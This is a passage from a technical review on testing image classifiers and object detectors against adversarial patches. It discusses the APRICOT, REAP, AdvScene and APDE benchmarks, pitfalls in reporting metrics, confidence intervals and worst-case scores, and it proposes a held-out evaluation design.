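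For patches made for individual images, the tester can search for the smallest size that works instead of attacking at every size. With seven nested sizes, the tester tries the middle one first, then the middle one of the smaller sizes if the attack succeeds or of the larger sizes if it fails, and so on. This takes three attacks per image instead of seven. The search relies on larger patches never doing worse than smaller ones, so the tester has to check first that this holds for the attacks.

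*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) proposes two more ways to reduce computation, both developed for whole-image noise. It chooses better starting points than purely random ones, and it uses fewer steps on images that seem very hard to attack, leaving more for images where an attack is more likely to succeed. Unequal step counts don't suit universal patches, which have to work on all images at once. They can also make a defense look better than it is if more steps would have broken it on the hard images, so the tester should run the full attack on a random sample of those images.

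## Testing in real scenes: photographs, annotated images and reconstructions

A tester who pastes a patch into a digital image chooses its size and position directly. In a real scene, both depend on where the camera stands and what the patch is stuck to. For a flat patch of width W and height H at distance d, turned sideways by an angle φ, the size in the image is roughly

width = f · W · cos φ / d and height = f · H / d

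where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a 25 cm square measures 83×83 pixels at 3 m and 28×28 at 9 m, a ninth of the area. Turned by 60° at 3 m, it measures about 42×83, so the square has become a strip. One printed patch therefore gives a whole series of sizes and shapes, but the tester can't change one of these and hold the rest fixed.

Testers can get some of that control back in four main ways. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) provides photographs of printed patches. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) annotates real driving images so that a tester can draw any patch onto the traffic signs in them. Simulation benchmarks such as PADetBench, which covers 23 attacks and 48 detectors, build the whole scene in software. *AdvScene* reconstructs a real place in 3D from photographs and moves a virtual camera through it.

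| Design | What the tester can vary | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (Braunegg and colleagues) | Only which photographs to use | Patches, places, distances, angles, light |
| Annotated images (Hingun and colleagues) | The patch and its size | Camera, light and sign in each image |
| Simulation (PADetBench) | Camera, light and scene | The artificial look of the objects and places |
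| Reconstruction (*AdvScene*) | The patch, camera position, distance and angle | The place and its light |

Simulation gives testers the most control, but a simulated street may not match any street where the system will run. Testers can use simulation to find which conditions matter, and then have to check those conditions with photographs.

### Photographs of printed patches

APRICOT contains 1,011 photographs of 60 patches. Braunegg and colleagues optimized one round and one square patch for each combination of three detectors and ten object classes, such as apple, cat and suitcase. They printed every patch 10 inches wide, and 20 volunteers photographed the patches in public places with their phones. All 60 are appearing attacks. The table shows how often, in percent, each detector reported an object at the position of a patch made for it.

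| Detector | Target object, pasted patch | Target object, printed patch | Any object, pasted patch | Any object, printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

Braunegg and colleagues conclude that fooling detectors in the wild is hard. But the pasted patches were much larger than the printed ones, covering 5% to 25% of the image, while a printed patch typically covers about 2% of the photograph. Among Faster R-CNN's patches that cover less than 10%, the printed ones produced the target object more often than the pasted ones, at 15% compared with 7%. The rate for any object was still lower for printed patches, at 41% compared with 80%. Printing and photographing a patch probably weakens it, but by less than the table suggests.

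APRICOT has no photographs of boards without adversarial patterns, so the "any object" figures are hard to interpret. The detectors often mistook square patches for televisions or books and round ones for frisbees or doughnuts, and a brightly coloured, non-adversarial board might cause some of the same errors.

The missing control matters for defenses too. Braunegg and colleagues trained networks to find patches pasted on artificial images, then tested the networks on APRICOT. A network that also learned to recognize ordinary objects reached 94.3 AP@0.5 when its training patches were adversarial and 93.6 when they were random noise. The gap was much wider, 73.9 to 47.8, when the networks learned only to find patches. The 93.6 score means that a patch detector can do very well on APRICOT by looking for colourful, highly textured shapes. Braunegg and colleagues point out that an attacker could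 avoid such a detector by using the colours and textures of natural scenes.

The photographs are also fixed, so researchers cannot optimize the patches again for a new detector or defense. APRICOT therefore tests any model other than the original three with patches optimized for a different model. It provides little evidence about steep angles, since only 15 photographs show a patch turned by more than 45°.

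Zheng and colleagues controlled the conditions more closely when they tested the defenses in APDE on printed patches. They photographed 30 patches at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, at five light levels and at angles from −90° to 90°, taking 540 frames in all. AP rose from 60% to 85% as distance increased. The defenses did worst when the camera was within about 30° of head-on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. An average over all angles therefore overstates how well the defenses do near head-on, where the patches work best. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defenses.

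The 540 frames include only 18 per patch. Photographing every patch at every distance and light level, even with only three angle ranges, would take 1,350 frames. Some patches must therefore be missing from some conditions, so part of the difference between two conditions may come from differences between the patches.

In the digital test, PAD had a mean AP@0.5 of 76.12, just below the best defense, NutNet, at 76.53. PAD would probably rank lower on the photographs, because it tends to mistake people in them for patches.

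### Drawing patches onto real signs

REAP contains 14,651 signs in real street photographs. For each sign, Hingun and colleagues marked the points needed to calculate how a flat patch on it would tilt and shrink. They also estimated two lighting values, α and β, and changed each patch pixel p to αp + β. β is a low percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the matching high percentile minus β. If these percentiles are 0.1 and 0.5 on a shaded sign, then β = 0.1 and α = 0.4. A white patch pixel (1) becomes 0.5 and a black one (0) becomes 0.1, so the patch keeps 40% of its contrast.

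An attacker can compute gradients through all of these steps, so REAP, unlike APRICOT, allows adaptive attacks. Evaluating one patch set on the whole benchmark takes at most about five hours on a single graphics card.

Lighting mattered more than perspective. Under attack, Faster R-CNN scored 53.2 mAP with the full rendering, 49.9 when the patch was only moved and scaled, and 39.3 without the lighting step. The score also depends on which percentiles set α and β. YOLOF, another convolutional detector, scored 41.7 with the 5th and 95th percentiles and 50.4 with the 30th and 70th, because a narrower range leaves the patch with less contrast. Hingun and colleagues used the 20th and 80th in their later experiments. They compared the rendering's pixel values and corner positions with photographs of real patches on signs, but did not compare the detectors' errors.

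The REAP paper also reports a simpler test, of a kind common in earlier work, in which a drawn sign with a patch is pasted at random places. An attack counts as successful if the detector misses or mislabels a sign that it gets right without the patch. Against Faster R-CNN, a 10×10-inch patch succeeded on 73.1% of the drawn signs, compared with 39.2% on REAP. Against YOLOF, it succeeded on 88.6% and 38.9%, respectively. All four rates are averages over 11 classes of sign.

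REAP fixes the patch's size in inches, so the same patch covers a much larger share of some signs than of others. The next table gives these shares and the attack success rates against the undefended Faster R-CNN. The shares are calculated from the dimensions that Hingun and colleagues assign to each sign class.

| Sign | Share covered by a 10×10-inch patch | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Small rectangle | 23% | 62.0% |
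| Square | 18% | 80.1% |
| Triangle | 18% | 65.7% |
| Circle | 15% | 26.2% |
| Upside-down triangle | 10% | 3.8% |
| Octagon | 9% | 27.7% |
| Large rectangle | 6% | 10.2% |

Attacks succeed much more often on signs where the patch covers a larger share of the surface, although the results for the upside-down triangle show that coverage isn't the only factor. A single average for "the 10×10-inch patch" combines results for several patch sizes relative to the sign, so testers should report each relative size separately.

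The shares are approximate because REAP assumes one size for each class of sign. It treats all stop signs as 36 inches across, but real ones measure 24 to 48 inches. On a 24-inch sign, a real 10-inch patch would cover 2.25 times the share shown in REAP.

### What REAP's 1% covers

In REAP's best-known result, patches fool an undefended detector on at most about 28% of signs and an adversarially trained one on about 1%. Hingun and colleagues report that the training lowers mAP on clean images by about 5 points, although their main table of results doesn't show that loss.

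Both success rates are for DINO, a transformer-based detector, with the smallest of the three patch sizes, 10×10 inches. Two other detectors trained the same way, Faster R-CNN and YOLOF, failed on 5% to 64% of signs, depending on the detector and patch size.

The test that produced the 1% figure held out very little from training. Hingun and colleagues used the DPatch attack both to train the detectors and in the main test. The training patches appeared at random positions, so the test positions were probably not new either. They don't state the size of the training patches, so it is unclear whether 10×10 inches was a new size. The result shows that adversarial training can work very well against new patches from the attack used in training, even with realistic perspective and lighting, but it is not evidence of resistance to unseen sizes or shapes.

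A separate experiment did hold the attack out of training. RP2 optimizes a patch to make the detector mislabel the sign, while DPatch raises the detector's whole training loss, which also covers the box's position and whether there is an object. The table shows average success rates in percent for 10×10-inch patches. Where Hingun and colleagues tried two optimizers, it gives the higher rate.

| Detector | Attack used in training | Tested with RP2 | Tested with DPatch |
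|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | None | 39.0 | 41.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | DPatch | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | RP2 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| YOLOF | None | 48.0 | 43.3 |
| YOLOF | DPatch | 17.7 | 12.7 |

In a poster of the same title, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) wrote that adversarial training "seems to also overfit to the attack". Two of the three trained detectors do fail more often against the attack they weren't trained on, but the effect is modest, and each keeps most of its advantage over the undefended version. These results are more encouraging than the 1% figure because the attack method, at least, was new, although patch size and position were not varied.

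Hingun and colleagues also optimized a separate patch for every image, knowing exactly how it would appear there. This raised the success rate by about 10 points on the trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF and by 2.6 points on the trained DINO. They could run only 100 optimization steps per patch instead of 1,000, so a longer attack might do better.

At the other extreme of size, Hingun and colleagues covered the whole face of each sign with a 50×50-inch patch. The trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOF failed on about 99% of signs, as did all three undefended detectors. The trained DINO failed on only 66%, apparently because it could recognize signs by their outlines. It got 98% of the small diamonds right but only about 5% of the large ones, so it was probably classifying nearly every covered diamond as small. With finer classes, which cannot be told apart by outline alone, its failure rate rose to 78%.

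### Following one patch through a reconstructed place

REAP draws a patch into each photograph only from the camera's original viewpoint. *AdvScene* finds the other viewpoints from which the same patch still works. It fits many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs to photographs of a place (3D Gaussian splatting), so that the place can be rendered from positions where nobody took a picture. The tester optimizes a patch in one chosen view, attaches it to the object's surface in the reconstruction, and runs the model on many other views. The conditions under which the attack succeeds form the patch's "operational envelope".

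The paper compares these drawings with photographs of seven real objects, including three road signs and a laptop, at matching camera positions. It also tests the common shortcut of warping a flat patch and pasting it over the image. The table shows attack success rates (%) for some of the conditions.

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Reconstruction | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57 | 58.55 | 50.02 |
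| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19 | 0.00 | 59.85 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96 | 53.40 | 47.19 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70 | 42.17 | 13.89 |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24 | 34.79 | 8.33 |
| All | All | 45.26 | 45.96 | 51.72 |

From the bottom row, *AdvScene* calculates a consistency with the photographs of 99.30% for the reconstruction and 93.54% for the overlay. These figures overstate the agreement because overestimates in some conditions cancel underestimates in others. The overlay gets 93.54% even though it is off by 60 points at close range and steep angles. Averaged over the paper's eight combinations of distance and angle, the reconstruction is still clearly closer to the photographs, with a gap of 6.3 points compared with 19.0 for the overlay.

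It is least accurate beyond 3 m, where it overestimates the attack by 15 to 17 points. The paper's larger experiments therefore concentrate on near and medium distances. They cover 59 scenes built around single objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. But drivers usually see signs from more than 3 m away, and the comparison with photographs used an image classifier, while the driving scenes test detectors. I would not rely on the driving results unless photographs confirmed them.

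In each scene, the software renders 2,457 views, changing one of nine factors at a time, such as distance or the camera's tilt. Attacks that target one chosen label work best near the view used for optimization and weaken as the camera moves away. Rolling the camera about its own axis makes little difference.

Patches optimized without random transformations worked in almost no view except the original. Adding only blur, noise and compression during optimization hardly helped, but varying rotation, scale and perspective made the patches work across a much wider range of views.

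For untargeted and hiding attacks, *AdvScene* subtracts the model's failure rate on the same views without a patch. This removes failures caused by difficult viewpoints, but not those caused by covering part of the object, and the standard patch covers 20% of it. Testing a grey patch attached to the same surface would distinguish failures caused by covering the object from those caused by the adversarial pattern.

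These experiments use ordinary classifiers and detectors without patch defenses. To test a defense this way, a tester would optimize the patch against the defended model in the chosen view, attach it, and compare the envelopes with the defense on and off. Comparing them at a single viewpoint isn't enough, because the paper's two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, stop detecting the object under different conditions from each other.

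### Small patches on signs and large textures on people

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. But the printed clothes that Zhang and colleagues filmed hid the wearer from an undefended detector in 96% of frames. They worked despite printing, folds and a real camera, so realism alone can't explain why REAP's patches did so much worse.

Covered area is the most likely reason. A shirt and trousers cover most of a person, while REAP's small patch covers between about 6% and 23% of the signs in the table above. REAP's results support this. In earlier experiments on undefended detectors, Hingun and colleagues compared three patch sizes. The table shows the average success rates, in percent, for the smallest and the largest.

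| Detector | Patch | Drawn signs | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | One of 10×10 inches | 49.6 | 24.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two of 10×20 inches | 99.5 | 76.2 |
| YOLOv5 | One of 10×10 inches | 72.2 | 44.4 |
| YOLOv5 | Two of 10×20 inches | 100 | 85.0 |

Realistic rendering halves the small patch's success rate against Faster R-CNN but reduces the large pair's by less than a quarter. The large pair, which has four times the area, still succeeds on most signs under realistic rendering. The conclusion that patches are a minor threat therefore holds at best for small patches.

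The objects also differ. A traffic sign is flat and has a standard outline, which a detector can use even when a patch covers the sign's face. Clothing covers much of what a detector could use to recognize a person, and the pattern on it follows the body as it turns.

Attacker knowledge probably explains less, because both attackers had full access to the undefended detector. But Hingun and colleagues made one patch for a whole class of signs from 50 images, whereas Zhang and colleagues optimized their texture on a 3D figure in 376 scenes. When Hingun and colleagues made a separate patch for each sign, attack success rose by about 40% in relative terms, so their class-wide patches were well short of the worst case.

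No experiment has yet changed these factors one at a time. As a first step, researchers could use REAP's tools to enlarge the patch on each class of sign until it covers the same share of the sign as the clothes cover of a person, with a grey patch of equal size as a control. If the patch's success rate then approaches that of the clothes and the grey patch does little harm, area was the main reason for the gap.

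## Choosing the figures to report and spotting those that hide failure

A test over many patch sizes, shapes, positions and scenes can produce hundreds of scores, but papers usually sum up a defense in one or two numbers. Poorly chosen numbers can hide a defense's failures on some unseen patches. APDE, the benchmark for detector defenses, publishes enough detail to show how this happens.

### Averages and minima

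Zheng and colleagues tested nine uncertified defenses against hiding attacks on 11 detectors. The table shows three AP@0.5 figures for people: the mean over attacks and detectors, the lowest single score, and the mean on images without patches, where the undefended detectors score 92.70.

| Defense | Mean under attack | Lowest score | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 |
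| PAD | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 |
| NAPGuard | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 |
| LGS | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 |
| SAC | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 |
| Jedi | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 |
| Zmask | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 |
| DIFFender | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 |

The means of the top three defenses are within 0.6 points of each other, but their lowest scores differ by almost 15. Comparing PAD and NutNet by their means alone would miss PAD's drop to 40.99 on the detector CenterNet, where NutNet never scores below 62.71.

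An average over detectors can also hide a detector that the defense makes worse. YOLOv7 scores 65.14 under attack without any defense and 63.66 with NutNet, the defense with the best overall mean. NutNet also lowers YOLOv7's score on images without patches from 95.58 to 87.20, which may explain much of the drop under attack.

Even the minima in the table must leave out at least two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. SAC's lowest score in the table is 20.62, but it scored 4.17 against AdvCloak in the same benchmark. Ad-YOLO's is 26.59, but it scored 8.19 against AdvTshirt. A paper that reports a minimum should list the test cells that minimum covers.

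### Weak attacks and mismatched baselines

Adding a weak attack to a benchmark raises every defense's average score, including that of a defense that does nothing. Two of APDE's attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, use image generators to make patches that look like dogs. These patches lower undefended scores much less than the others do.

| Attack | No defense | SAC | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 | 73.55 | 68.03 |
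| TC-EGA | 44.41 | 58.75 | 72.78 | 80.16 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | 52.37 | 68.36 | 72.32 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | 73.47 | 83.15 | 80.50 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | 71.42 | 84.59 | 81.32 |

SAC scores 73.47 against GNAP, its best result in the table, but the detectors score 73.48 without it. SAC averages 53.3 on the first three attacks and 61.0 on all five, so including two attacks where it has no effect raises its average by almost 8 points. DIFFender scores 67.51 against GNAP, about 6 points worse than no defense.

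Zheng and colleagues describe the dog patches (GNAP) as bypassing defenses, which is partly true. GNAP lowers AP by about 19 points from the clean score of 92.70, and PAD recovers half of that loss. T-SEA lowers AP by about 56 points, and PAD recovers two thirds. PAD therefore recovers a smaller share of the loss from GNAP, although its AP against GNAP is almost 10 points higher than against T-SEA.

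A baseline can also mislead if it comes from different test cells than the defended score. Next to the means in the first table, Zheng and colleagues give an average of 30.74 for the undefended detectors, so SAC appears to gain 30 points. On the five attacks above, it gains only 9 points on average. If the five scores above cover all 11 detectors, 30.74 can't be the average over the eight attacks that ran on all 11, because that average would be 32.4 even if the other three attacks had reduced AP to zero. The baseline probably comes from a stronger selection of attacks than the defended means.

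Whether a high AP is good also depends on the attacker's aim. A defense should score high under a hiding attack but low under an appearing attack, where the only "people" to find are patches. (The caption of APDE's shape results mistakenly calls a lower AP better.) In a test of one appearing attack, Zheng and colleagues report an AP of 0.0 for both PAD and NutNet on all six detectors. This is a real improvement on YOLOv2, where the undefended score is 35.43, but on Mask R-CNN the undefended score is only 1.78, so the attack barely worked even without a defense. A detector that never reported anyone would also score 0.0, so such results should also include the score on ordinary photographs of people.

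### Finding the patch and protecting the detector

Some papers judge a defense only by how accurately it locates patches. In APDE, NAPGuard locates them best by a wide margin, but NutNet has the highest mean AP and the lowest attack success rate despite its mediocre patch outlines.

How closely a defense outlines the patches can be a poor indicator of how well the detector performs. For AdvPatch, SAC, PAD and NutNet get almost the same pooled overlap with the true patches, 20.9%, 21.4% and 20.8%, but the detector's AP is 52.37 with SAC, 68.36 with PAD and 72.32 with NutNet.

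Two very different errors can get the same overlap score. For example, if a patch covers 1,000 pixels, a defense that blacks out the whole patch and 3,000 pixels of background scores 25%, and so does one that blacks out 250 pixels of the patch and no background. The first removes the attack, but the second leaves three quarters of the patch in place. Overlap scores still help explain why a defense failed, as long as the paper also reports how well the detector works after the masking.

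### How the denominator changes the ranking

Robust accuracy counts all test images, while many attack success rates count only images that the model classifies correctly without a patch. The two metrics can rank defenses in opposite orders, as in this invented example with 1,000 images. The example assumes that a defense classifies an image correctly without the patch whenever it does so with the patch.

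| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Right without a patch | 900 | 700 |
| Right with a patch | 540 | 490 |
| Robust accuracy | 54% | 49% |
| Attack success on images right without a patch | 360/900 = 40% | 210/700 = 30% |

Defense A classifies more images correctly under attack, but Defense B has the lower attack success rate because it misclassifies 200 more images before the attack, and the attack can't succeed on those. The ranking of two models in ImageNet-Patch also depends on the metric. MobileNet has higher robust accuracy than the Engstrom model but keeps 73% of its clean accuracy, compared with 79% for the Engstrom model.

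Robust accuracy, reported alongside clean accuracy, is the better guide for someone who needs correct labels. The success rate is more useful for studying what the patch does. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that papers differ on whether an image must be classified correctly to begin with. Publishing four counts avoids this ambiguity: images classified correctly both times, only without the patch, only with it, and neither time. Readers can then calculate either figure. If the results for each image are also public, they can compare two defenses on the images that both classify correctly without a patch.

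Targeted success is also the wrong figure to report when any error matters. In Pintor and colleagues' results, it stays near zero for the adversarially trained models even though their accuracy drops by 13 points or more.

### What the defense costs without an attack

Most images that a deployed system processes carry no patch, so a small loss on clean images can outweigh a gain under attack. NutNet beats NAPGuard by 0.59 points under attack but scores 3.27 points lower on clean images. Weighting the two scores by how often patches occur gives NutNet the higher total only when more than about 85% of images carry a patch. AP doesn't combine exactly this way, but the conclusion would hold even if the 85% figure were far off.

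The average drop in clean AP can also understate the drop on a particular detector. DIFFender lowers clean AP by about 6 points on average, but by 16 on DDETR, a transformer-based detector.

For defenses that raise an alarm instead of correcting the label, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a curve showing how clean accuracy falls as the threshold for rejecting images changes. A single detection rate is easy to improve by making the alarm more sensitive.

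### One size, one patch or one seed

Researchers often choose a patch size because earlier papers used it. Zhou and colleagues did this in their main comparison of HiCert with other defenses on ImageNet, where they used a 32-pixel square. They also tested seven sizes from 16 to 112 pixels, and those results are much more informative.

Kang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 against small pixel changes and tested it on adversarial warping of the whole image. The model seemed robust to slight warping, but its robustness disappeared when the warping was strong. They therefore choose a range of attack strengths that starts where a model trained on the attack is almost unaffected and ends where its accuracy drops below 25% or the images confuse people. A patch test also hides failure if most of its patch sizes are very small, because these easy cases raise the average.

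A tester needs several patches per cell, each optimized from a different random start, because results can vary widely between patches, as Kumar and Agarwal's experiment showed. Testing one patch on more photographs doesn't measure that variation. For a trained defense, the tester ideally needs several training runs as well.

### Confidence intervals

For an accuracy p measured on n independent images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

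p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and ±9.8 for 100. Average precision (AP) has no such simple formula, but a tester can estimate its interval with a bootstrap, which means drawing images at random with replacement, recomputing AP, and repeating this a few thousand times. All boxes from one image have to stay together because they aren't independent.

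Testing two defenses on the same images allows a more precise comparison. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, there are 60 that only the first defense gets right and 30 that only the second gets right. The difference is 3 points, with an interval of about ±1.9 points, so the first defense is probably better. Treating the results as if they came from separate sets of images could widen the interval to ±4.4 points and wrongly suggest that the difference might be due to chance.

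These intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of images but not from the choice of patches. ImageNet-Patch has 50,000 images, which would give an interval of about ±0.4 points at 50% accuracy if the images were independent. But the dataset uses only ten patches. If accuracy varied between patches with a standard deviation of 8 points, the interval for average accuracy on new patches made the same way would be about ±5.7 points.

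Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) faced a similar problem outside patch research in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*. They evaluated each trained model on ten random splits of the data, so the ten results were not independent. Their bootstrap resamples the training runs, then the splits within each run. A patch tester can resample the patches, then the photographs, using the same resampled photographs for every patch if all patches were tested on the same ones. With only three patches, the interval is still rough, as Octadion and colleagues say of their own results with three training runs.

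### Reporting the worst cell without exaggerating it

The lowest of many noisy scores is too low on average, because it tends to come from a cell where random error lowered the score as well as one that was hard. Suppose a defense has a true accuracy of 50% in all 144 cells of a grid, and each cell is tested on its own set of images. The lowest measured score will be about 46% with 1,000 images per cell and about 37% with 100. Using the same images in every cell usually reduces this bias, because the scores then tend to be too high or too low together.

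Octadion and colleagues encountered this bias with only four groups. They measured how often a set of predicted labels contained the true label, aiming for 90%. The lowest group score was 1.8 to 4.5 points below the average across groups, about the gap that chance alone would produce if the method hit that target exactly in every group.

Noise also exaggerates the spread between cells. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows this for common measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups of people, especially when some groups are small. If each patch cell is tested on its own 100 images and accuracies are near 50%, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 points across cells, so a spread of that size may not reflect any real difference between them.

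The remedy is to find the worst cell on one half of the images and score it on the other half. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses this method for questions whose answers get worse when irrelevant text surrounds them. It divides the trials for each question in two, then uses one half to pick the questions that degrade most and the other half to measure how much they degrade. A single split is noisy, so the paper repeats the procedure over many random splits and averages the results.

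For patches, the tester splits the photographs, keeps the patches fixed, and makes sure that neither half contains photographs used to optimize them. The result has a small bias in the opposite direction, because the cell that looks worst on the first half may not be the worst one. On average,

lowest measured score ≤ true lowest score ≤ split-half score

so reporting both figures shows roughly where the true minimum lies. In the invented grid above, the split-half score would average 50%, which is correct.

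This bias doesn't explain the low minima in APDE. PAD's lowest score is 35 points below its mean, and NutNet's is 21 points below. With several hundred images per cell, noise would account for only a few points.

A tester can also average over the worst tenth of the cells, which is less sensitive to a single unlucky result. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) develops a related measure, a model's performance on the worst subpopulation of a chosen size. Its method fits the necessary models on one part of the data, estimates performance on the rest, and provides confidence intervals. A worst-tenth average needs the same kind of split, with the cells chosen on one part of the data and scored on the rest.

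An attacker who can choose a different patch for each image may do more damage than the worst cell suggests. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore recommends counting an image as correct only if the model withstands every attack on it:

per-image worst case = mean over images of [ min over attacks of correct (1) or wrong (0) ]

Suppose a square patch and a strip each cause errors on 400 of 1,000 images, with 100 images in common. Accuracy is 60% in both cells, but an attacker who can choose the patch for each image causes errors on 700, so the per-image worst-case accuracy is 30%. For a fixed set of patches and a defense without randomness, this figure is an ordinary average over images and doesn't have the bias of a minimum over cells. It falls as the tester adds cells, so a paper has to state the number of cells.

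### Measures for several attacks

Researchers working on attacks other than patches have proposed several ways to combine results into one score. The table applies four of them to a hypothetical defense tested at three patch sizes. Its accuracies (a) are 80%, 70% and 5%. The reference accuracies (r), from models trained on each size, are 85%, 80% and 50%.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
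| Unforeseen adversarial accuracy (UA2) | mean of a | 52 |
| Unforeseen adversarial robustness (UAR) | 100 × sum of a / sum of r | 72 |
| Competitiveness ratio, average | 100 × mean of a/r | 64 |
| Competitiveness ratio, worst | 100 × minimum of a/r | 10 |

The defense fails almost completely at the third size, but only the last measure makes this obvious. UAR gives the highest score because it adds up the accuracies before dividing, so the hardest size, where the reference accuracy is lowest, counts least. Kang and colleagues then average again, taking the mean UAR over their six held-out attacks (mUAR).

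In a later version of the paper, Kang and colleagues replaced this with UA2, a plain average over eight attacks at one strength each. UA2 needs no reference models, but it mixes hard attacks with easy ones. A ConvNeXt model trained on faint noise has a UA2 of 22.3, but its accuracy ranges from 2.5% against adversarial coloured polygons to 47.9% against an adversarial wood-grain pattern. The new version also includes eleven further attacks that developers may use for tuning, and a patch benchmark could easily do the same.

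*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the two competitiveness ratios. It tested 16 defended models on CIFAR-10 against 180 attacks, covering nine attack types at 20 strengths each. The best average ratio was 67.76 and the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. Every model did worse than random guessing against at least one attack. The top three models by worst-case ratio ranked fourth to sixth by average ratio. In another experiment, longer training raised the average ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio, so a developer who watched only the average would have kept training.

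None of the 180 attacks was a patch, and adapting these measures to patches would take some work. Dai and colleagues trained reference models directly on each attack and averaged three runs. Doing the same for 144 patch cells would take 432 runs, so a tester would have to limit the references to a few important cells. The benchmark also excludes models with random steps, missing gradients or an optimization loop, which would rule out defenses such as DIFFender and PAD.

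A ratio to a reference can also hide failure. If the reference model gets 10% right on a very large patch and the defense gets 9%, the ratio is 90% even though the defense is useless at that size. The ratio shows only how much of the achievable robustness a defense reaches, so a paper that reports it should also report the accuracy.

Dai and colleagues also propose a stability constant, which measures how suddenly accuracy changes when a model meets an attack slightly different from those in training:

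L = max |acc(P₁) − acc(P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|

P₁ is an attack used in training, and P₂ is any test attack whose strength is within 3 percentage points of P₁'s. An attack's strength, s, is the error of a reference model trained on that attack. Comparing attacks of similar strength suits patches because a defense trained on 50-pixel patches shouldn't fail on 55-pixel ones.

The formula is fragile because its denominator can be close to zero. The top model by average ratio has a constant of 1,901. A 19-point gap in accuracy between two attacks whose strengths differ by 0.01 points would produce about that value, and a strength difference that small could easily be noise in the reference models. Another model has a constant of only 1.75, perhaps partly because it was trained on just one of the 180 attacks, which leaves few pairs to compare.

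For patch size, a tester can measure sudden failure without reference models by fixing the step between sizes in advance. If each patch has twice the area of the one before, the measure is the largest drop in accuracy between neighbouring sizes. A drop from 70% to 30% between patches covering 6% and 12% of the image is easy to interpret, especially if a grey patch causes a drop of only 5 points over the same step.

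## A complete held-out evaluation, worked through

The following evaluation is a proposal based on the evidence so far, not an existing standard. It tests an image classifier with 224×224-pixel inputs. The developer trained the classifier on images that each had one square patch, placed at random and covering 5% of the image, and wants to claim that it also resists patches it was not trained on.

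### Declaring the training threat

Readers need to know what the developer trained on to tell whether a test patch is unseen, so the developer should publish a declaration like this one, with a way to check each line.

| Item | Declaration | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 50×50 pixels, 4.98% of the model's input | Count the patch pixels in the saved training masks |
| Shape | Upright square, never rotated or stretched | Look at the masks |
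| Position | Any of the 30,625 places where the patch fits in the image | Plot the positions in the masks |
| Count | One patch on half the training images, none on the rest | Count the masks |
| Attack | Untargeted, new patch for each image, 30 gradient steps, one random start | Run the training code |
| Changes after pasting | Left-right flips, no cropping or resizing | Read the training code |
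| Tuning | All settings chosen with 5% squares | Read the list of tuning runs |
| Other patches used | None, including ImageNet-Patch | Read the same list |

The last two lines depend partly on trust, because a developer could leave a run off the list. Checking the other lines requires the code and the trained model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends releasing both, and stresses that the released model should be the one that produced the published results. It cites a review of published defenses in which rebuilding the defenses took five times longer than attacking them.

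According to the same guide, an attack outside a defense's stated threat model doesn't break the defense. If the developer had claimed only that the defense resists single 5% squares, a failure at 20% would be useful information but wouldn't refute that claim. The failure does count against a claim about unseen patches.

### Choosing the cells

| Factor | Trained value | Other values |
|---|---|---|
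| Total area | 5% (side 50) | 1% (22), 2.5% (35), 10% (71), 20% (100) |
| Shape | Square | Disc, upright strip, level strip |
| Position | Random | In a corner, chosen by search |
| Count | One | Two, four |

The numbers in brackets are the side lengths of a single square patch in pixels. All shapes have equal area, and two or four patches split the total. The strips are four times as long as they are wide, so a 5% strip measures 25×100 pixels. Its length equals the side of the 20% square, so patch centres can come from the same range, between pixels 50 and 174 on each axis, in every cell that changes only the area or the shape.

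The other two position rules test a rare position and a stronger attacker, but neither is a held-out threat, because training patches could land anywhere. To claim robustness in unseen locations, the developer would have to train another copy with patches kept out of part of the image, then test with patches placed there.

DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* describes Armory as a testing platform within a programme to develop defenses against broad categories of attack. One test in Armory's *Scenarios* sets a precedent for large patches, allowing them to cover up to 25% of the image and varying their location and shape. Another test, on satellite data, shows why the grid should also include small patches. Patches covering 5, 10 and 15% of the image all reduced accuracy to zero, with or without a simple defense, so testing all three sizes revealed no more than testing one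 would have.

### Full grid or partial grid

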